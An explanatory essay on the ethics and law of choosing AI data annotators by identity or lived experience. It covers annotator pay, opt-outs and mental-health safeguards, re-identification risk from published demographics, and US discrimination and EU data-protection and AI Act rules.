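Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, had a chatbot interview annotators about their lives before they labelled ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender. Several annotators described discrimination, religious hostility or insecure immigration status. The researchers limited the interview to five turns and did not press people who gave short answers on sensitive subjects. The median time spent on everything except labelling rose from 7.9 minutes to 18.6. The researchers paid for this time, but on a platform that pays per label, annotators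 would spend nearly 11 more minutes disclosing personal information without pay.

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to reflect on how their social position shaped their judgements. Some returned to upsetting memories, and others held back. Developers who require annotators to explain their judgements may therefore get guarded answers from those with the most to say.

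### Pay

*Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report from Germany's development agency GIZ, cites wages of $1.50 to $2 an hour for data workers in poorer countries. Kenyans who worked on ChatGPT earned under $2 an hour, while Americans doing similar work earned about $15.

Unpaid waiting also lowers American workers' real hourly pay. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers. They reported a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, but only 30% were paid when no tasks were available. Someone who earned the median and waited another eight hours unpaid would make $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour. Respondents came from social media and workers' networks, so the survey may overrepresent dissatisfied workers.

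Local recruitment doesn't guarantee good pay. *GENDIS* paid its annotators about $4.40 a day in India, $8.60 in Nigeria and $10.47 to $13.92 in Kenya, following institutional rates for consultants. Assuming an eight-hour day, the Indian rate is 55 cents an hour. The job took 10 to 12 hours, so an Indian annotator would have earned about $6 for labelling 3,200 comments. Many builders don't publish the rates needed for this calculation.

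### Predatory inclusion

"Predatory inclusion" means including a disadvantaged group on terms that exploit its members. The phrase comes from research on race and student debt. Díaz and colleagues apply it to datasets that include marginalised people without enough attention to how builders collect and use the data.

The clearest example concerns photographs rather than labels. According to reports cited in *Bridging Research and Practice Through Conversation* (2024), contractors targeted homeless people and students for pictures of their faces, to make facial recognition datasets more diverse, and had instructions to deceive them if necessary. The systems might then have recognised more kinds of faces, but it is doubtful that this would have benefited the homeless people.

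*The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (2021) argues that including people from more of the world in data work can do harm, because labellers receive a tiny share of the profits. Some people inside AI companies share this worry. In *Going public* (2023), an interviewee described how earlier public participation could be reduced to "Oh, yeah, we talked to some Black people."

Leaving a group out can also harm its members, because a filter may then keep deleting their harmless posts. Whether including them is predatory depends on the terms. A builder can pay properly, say what the model is for, let annotators challenge the guidelines, and check afterwards whether the filter makes fewer mistakes about their group. Good pay removes only part of the objection if a company uses the labels solely to sell a product that never benefits the annotators' community.

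### Safeguards and whether people can use them

Annotators for *STEMTOX* (2025), a dataset of toxic memes, labelled no more than 50 items a day and had a daily 15-minute wellbeing session. At that pace, the 600 posts in the earlier example would take 12 working days. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) also recommends opt-outs, mental health resources and spreading difficult tasks across a team. Spreading tasks is hard when a builder wants only one small group's judgement, because it means recruiting more members of that group or accepting fewer labels.

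Scale AI told AFP that it warns workers about disturbing topics, lets them stop a task at any time, runs an anonymous hotline and pays at least the local minimum wage. In the American survey, which covered workers at many companies, 62% said their employer offered no mental health support and only 1% had a time limit on sensitive work. Most could opt out of that work, but 11% said they would lose their jobs if they refused to sign a consent form. One worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that opting out might mean having no tasks.

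An opt-out protects people only if they can move to other work at the same pay. Consent forms can serve mainly to protect the company. The Nation describes a rater at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, who received a waiver acknowledging the danger to mental health. She didn't sign it, and her conditions stayed the same.

Opt-outs can also change the labels. If the people a post hurts most skip it, the remaining ratings will make it look less harmful. The builder should record skips and report them alongside the ratings.

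### How a few traits can identify one person

Researchers who want to compare groups need to know who gave each label, but a few traits can be enough to identify someone. Suppose a builder publishes the gender, age band, race and education of 100 annotators, using two, four, five and four categories. That makes 160 combinations. If all were equally likely, the chance that nobody else shared a given annotator's combination would be:

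(159/160)^99 ≈ 54%

Real pools are less even, and people from small minorities, whom builders try hardest to recruit, are the most likely to be unique. A colleague who recognised the only Muslim woman over 60 in a dataset could read everything she had said about posts on religion or homosexuality.

In a panel of three, even one trait can be enough to identify an annotator. *GENDIS* therefore withheld its annotators' individual traits and reported instead that each team had one man and two women. If its labels had included the annotator's gender, anyone who knew the Nigerian man on the team could have picked out all his judgements. Totals can also reveal a person's traits, since someone who knows which two members of a team are women can work out that the third is a man. One of the nine annotators did not supply background information, so the researchers filled it in from what they already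 knew.

Prabhakaran and colleagues call for publishing annotators' backgrounds only where builders can do so responsibly, so *GENDIS* was right to withhold them. Its panels were so small that releasing individual traits would have risked identifying annotators and taught readers almost nothing. The case for publishing is stronger with several hundred annotators, because comparing them by background is informative and the builder can merge categories until several people share each combination of traits.

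The builder of the hypothetical tweet dataset merges categories in this way and requires researchers to explain how they will use the data. The builder also keeps no record linking people to their responses, so annotators cannot later withdraw their labels. To allow withdrawal, a builder has to keep such a record and protect it.

### US law on choosing people by race or sex

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 employees to refuse to hire someone because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that "sex" covers sexual orientation and being transgender. The Act allows an exception where religion, sex or national origin is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning the job requires it, but there is no such exception for race or colour. An AI developer therefore cannot defend hiring only Black employees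 by arguing that they are better at recognising racism.

In 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, also said that employers cannot justify decisions based on race by citing a business interest in diversity or a client's preference. An AI company's request for annotators of a certain race would be a client preference.

Section 1981, which dates from 1866, gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". It covers race and ethnicity but not sex or religion. It applies to employers of any size, and courts have applied it to independent contractors.

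| Annotator's position | Title VII | Section 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Applies if the employer has at least 15 employees | Applies to race |
| Independent contractor | Generally does not apply | Applies to race |
| Paid research participant | Generally does not apply, unless the person is also an employee | Probably applies to race if taking part is a contract |

AWU-CWA and TechEquity write that contractors are not protected by antidiscrimination laws. That is broadly true of Title VII, but Section 1981 and some state and city laws do protect contractors.

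The closest precedent is *Ferrill v. Parker Group* (1999), a telemarketing case in which a federal appeals court held that a company had violated Section 1981 by assigning Black employees to call Black voters and white employees to call white voters. The court found intentional discrimination even though the company had not acted out of hostility. Sending posts about Black people only to Black annotators looks similar, particularly if those posts are more distressing than the rest.

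Quotas meant to mirror the population are also risky. Once the places for white annotators are full, the builder rejects the next white applicant because of race. It is safer to advertise widely, accept anyone who can do the task and weight their labels afterwards to correct the balance, since nobody loses work because of their race. But weighting can't add the views of people who never applied.

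Calling the work research doesn't clearly exempt it from discrimination law. The federal rules on human-subjects research require a fair selection of participants, but they don't override that law. The same people can also be both workers and participants. *Directed Social Regard* (2026) used four temporary workers, hired through a staffing agency at $15 an hour, and also had ethics approval and signed consent. In 2024 an appeals court found that a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women probably violated Section 1981, because entering it created a contract. A paid agreement to label posts looks at least as much like a contract.

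No US court appears to have ruled on choosing annotators by identity, and academic studies with racial quotas are common. OpenAI's 2022 decision not to hire by demographics was the cautious choice. Title VII doesn't protect foreign citizens working abroad, so when a US company hires Kenyans in Kenya, mainly Kenyan law applies.

### European law on sensitive data

EU equality law is somewhat more flexible about race than US law, since it lets member states allow selection by ethnic origin where this is a "genuine and determining occupational requirement". Builders would still have to show that a labelling job meets this test.

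Projects that record annotators' demographics also need a legal basis for doing so. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, or that concern health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Age and gender are not on the list, but they are still personal data.

The most obvious exception is explicit consent, which people must give freely and can withdraw. An employee, or an applicant who needs the job, may not feel free to refuse. Another exception covers scientific research, but it depends on EU or national law and requires safeguards. This exception would fit a university study better than a company's routine labelling.

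The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, but removing names doesn't make data anonymous if someone could still reasonably work out who a person is. A table without names may therefore contain personal data if only one annotator has a certain combination of traits.

### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act sets rules for the data behind "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must state their assumptions, look for harmful biases and manage how they prepare data, including "annotation, labelling, cleaning". The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on.

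These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 10 requires representative data but doesn't say that annotators must be representative. A provider could use people from a single background to label a balanced set of job applications. But the provider has to look for biases and document how it labelled the data, so a regulator might still ask whether the annotators had introduced a bias. How far that duty extends is untested. Most toxicity filters and general chatbots fall outside the high-risk categories, so Article 10 would not cover most of the datasets that researchers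 have used to study annotators.

The Act lets providers process sensitive data in exceptional cases when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It is unclear whether this exception would cover a record of annotators' religion or sexuality. A provider would first have to show that other data would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.

### Selecting by experience or knowledge

A builder can avoid part of the difficulty of selecting by identity by testing applicants for the knowledge it needs. It could ask them to explain a reclaimed slur or a local gesture, then hire those who answer well. Outsiders who have learned the answer can pass, and nobody has to state their race. Companies already choose physicians and scientists for their knowledge.

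Screening annotators for experience may in practice mean screening them by demographics. To find people with "lived experience", Munir and colleagues used migration status for immigration, minority faith for religion, and sex, gender identity or sexual orientation for gender. These annotators found the posts more relevant to their own lives than people chosen for lacking the experience did, but they did not rate the posts as significantly more harmful. The study selected only 12 people for experience of religion and 12 for experience of gender, so it could have missed a real difference. Seven of the 52 people chosen for lacking the experience said they had it.

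The interviews had a larger effect than the selection. They raised the average harm rating from 2.78 to 3.12 out of 5 and increased disagreement among annotators. A builder might therefore learn more by helping a broad pool of annotators draw on their experience than by narrowing the pool. But annotators may have picked up from the interviews what answers the researchers hoped for.

Selecting by experience doesn't avoid all the legal problems. Someone who says that strangers harassed them for being gay has probably revealed their sexual orientation, which would make Article 9 apply again. Under Title VII, a test that disproportionately excludes one group can be unlawful unless it is related to the job, and using a test to disguise selection by race still counts as selecting by race.

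Choosing victims of harassment as annotators means showing them more abuse, and Díaz and colleagues acknowledge in their hypothetical example that the work could revive past trauma. Testing annotators for knowledge is less distressing, but it can't answer the fairness argument, because affected people who fail the test get no say.
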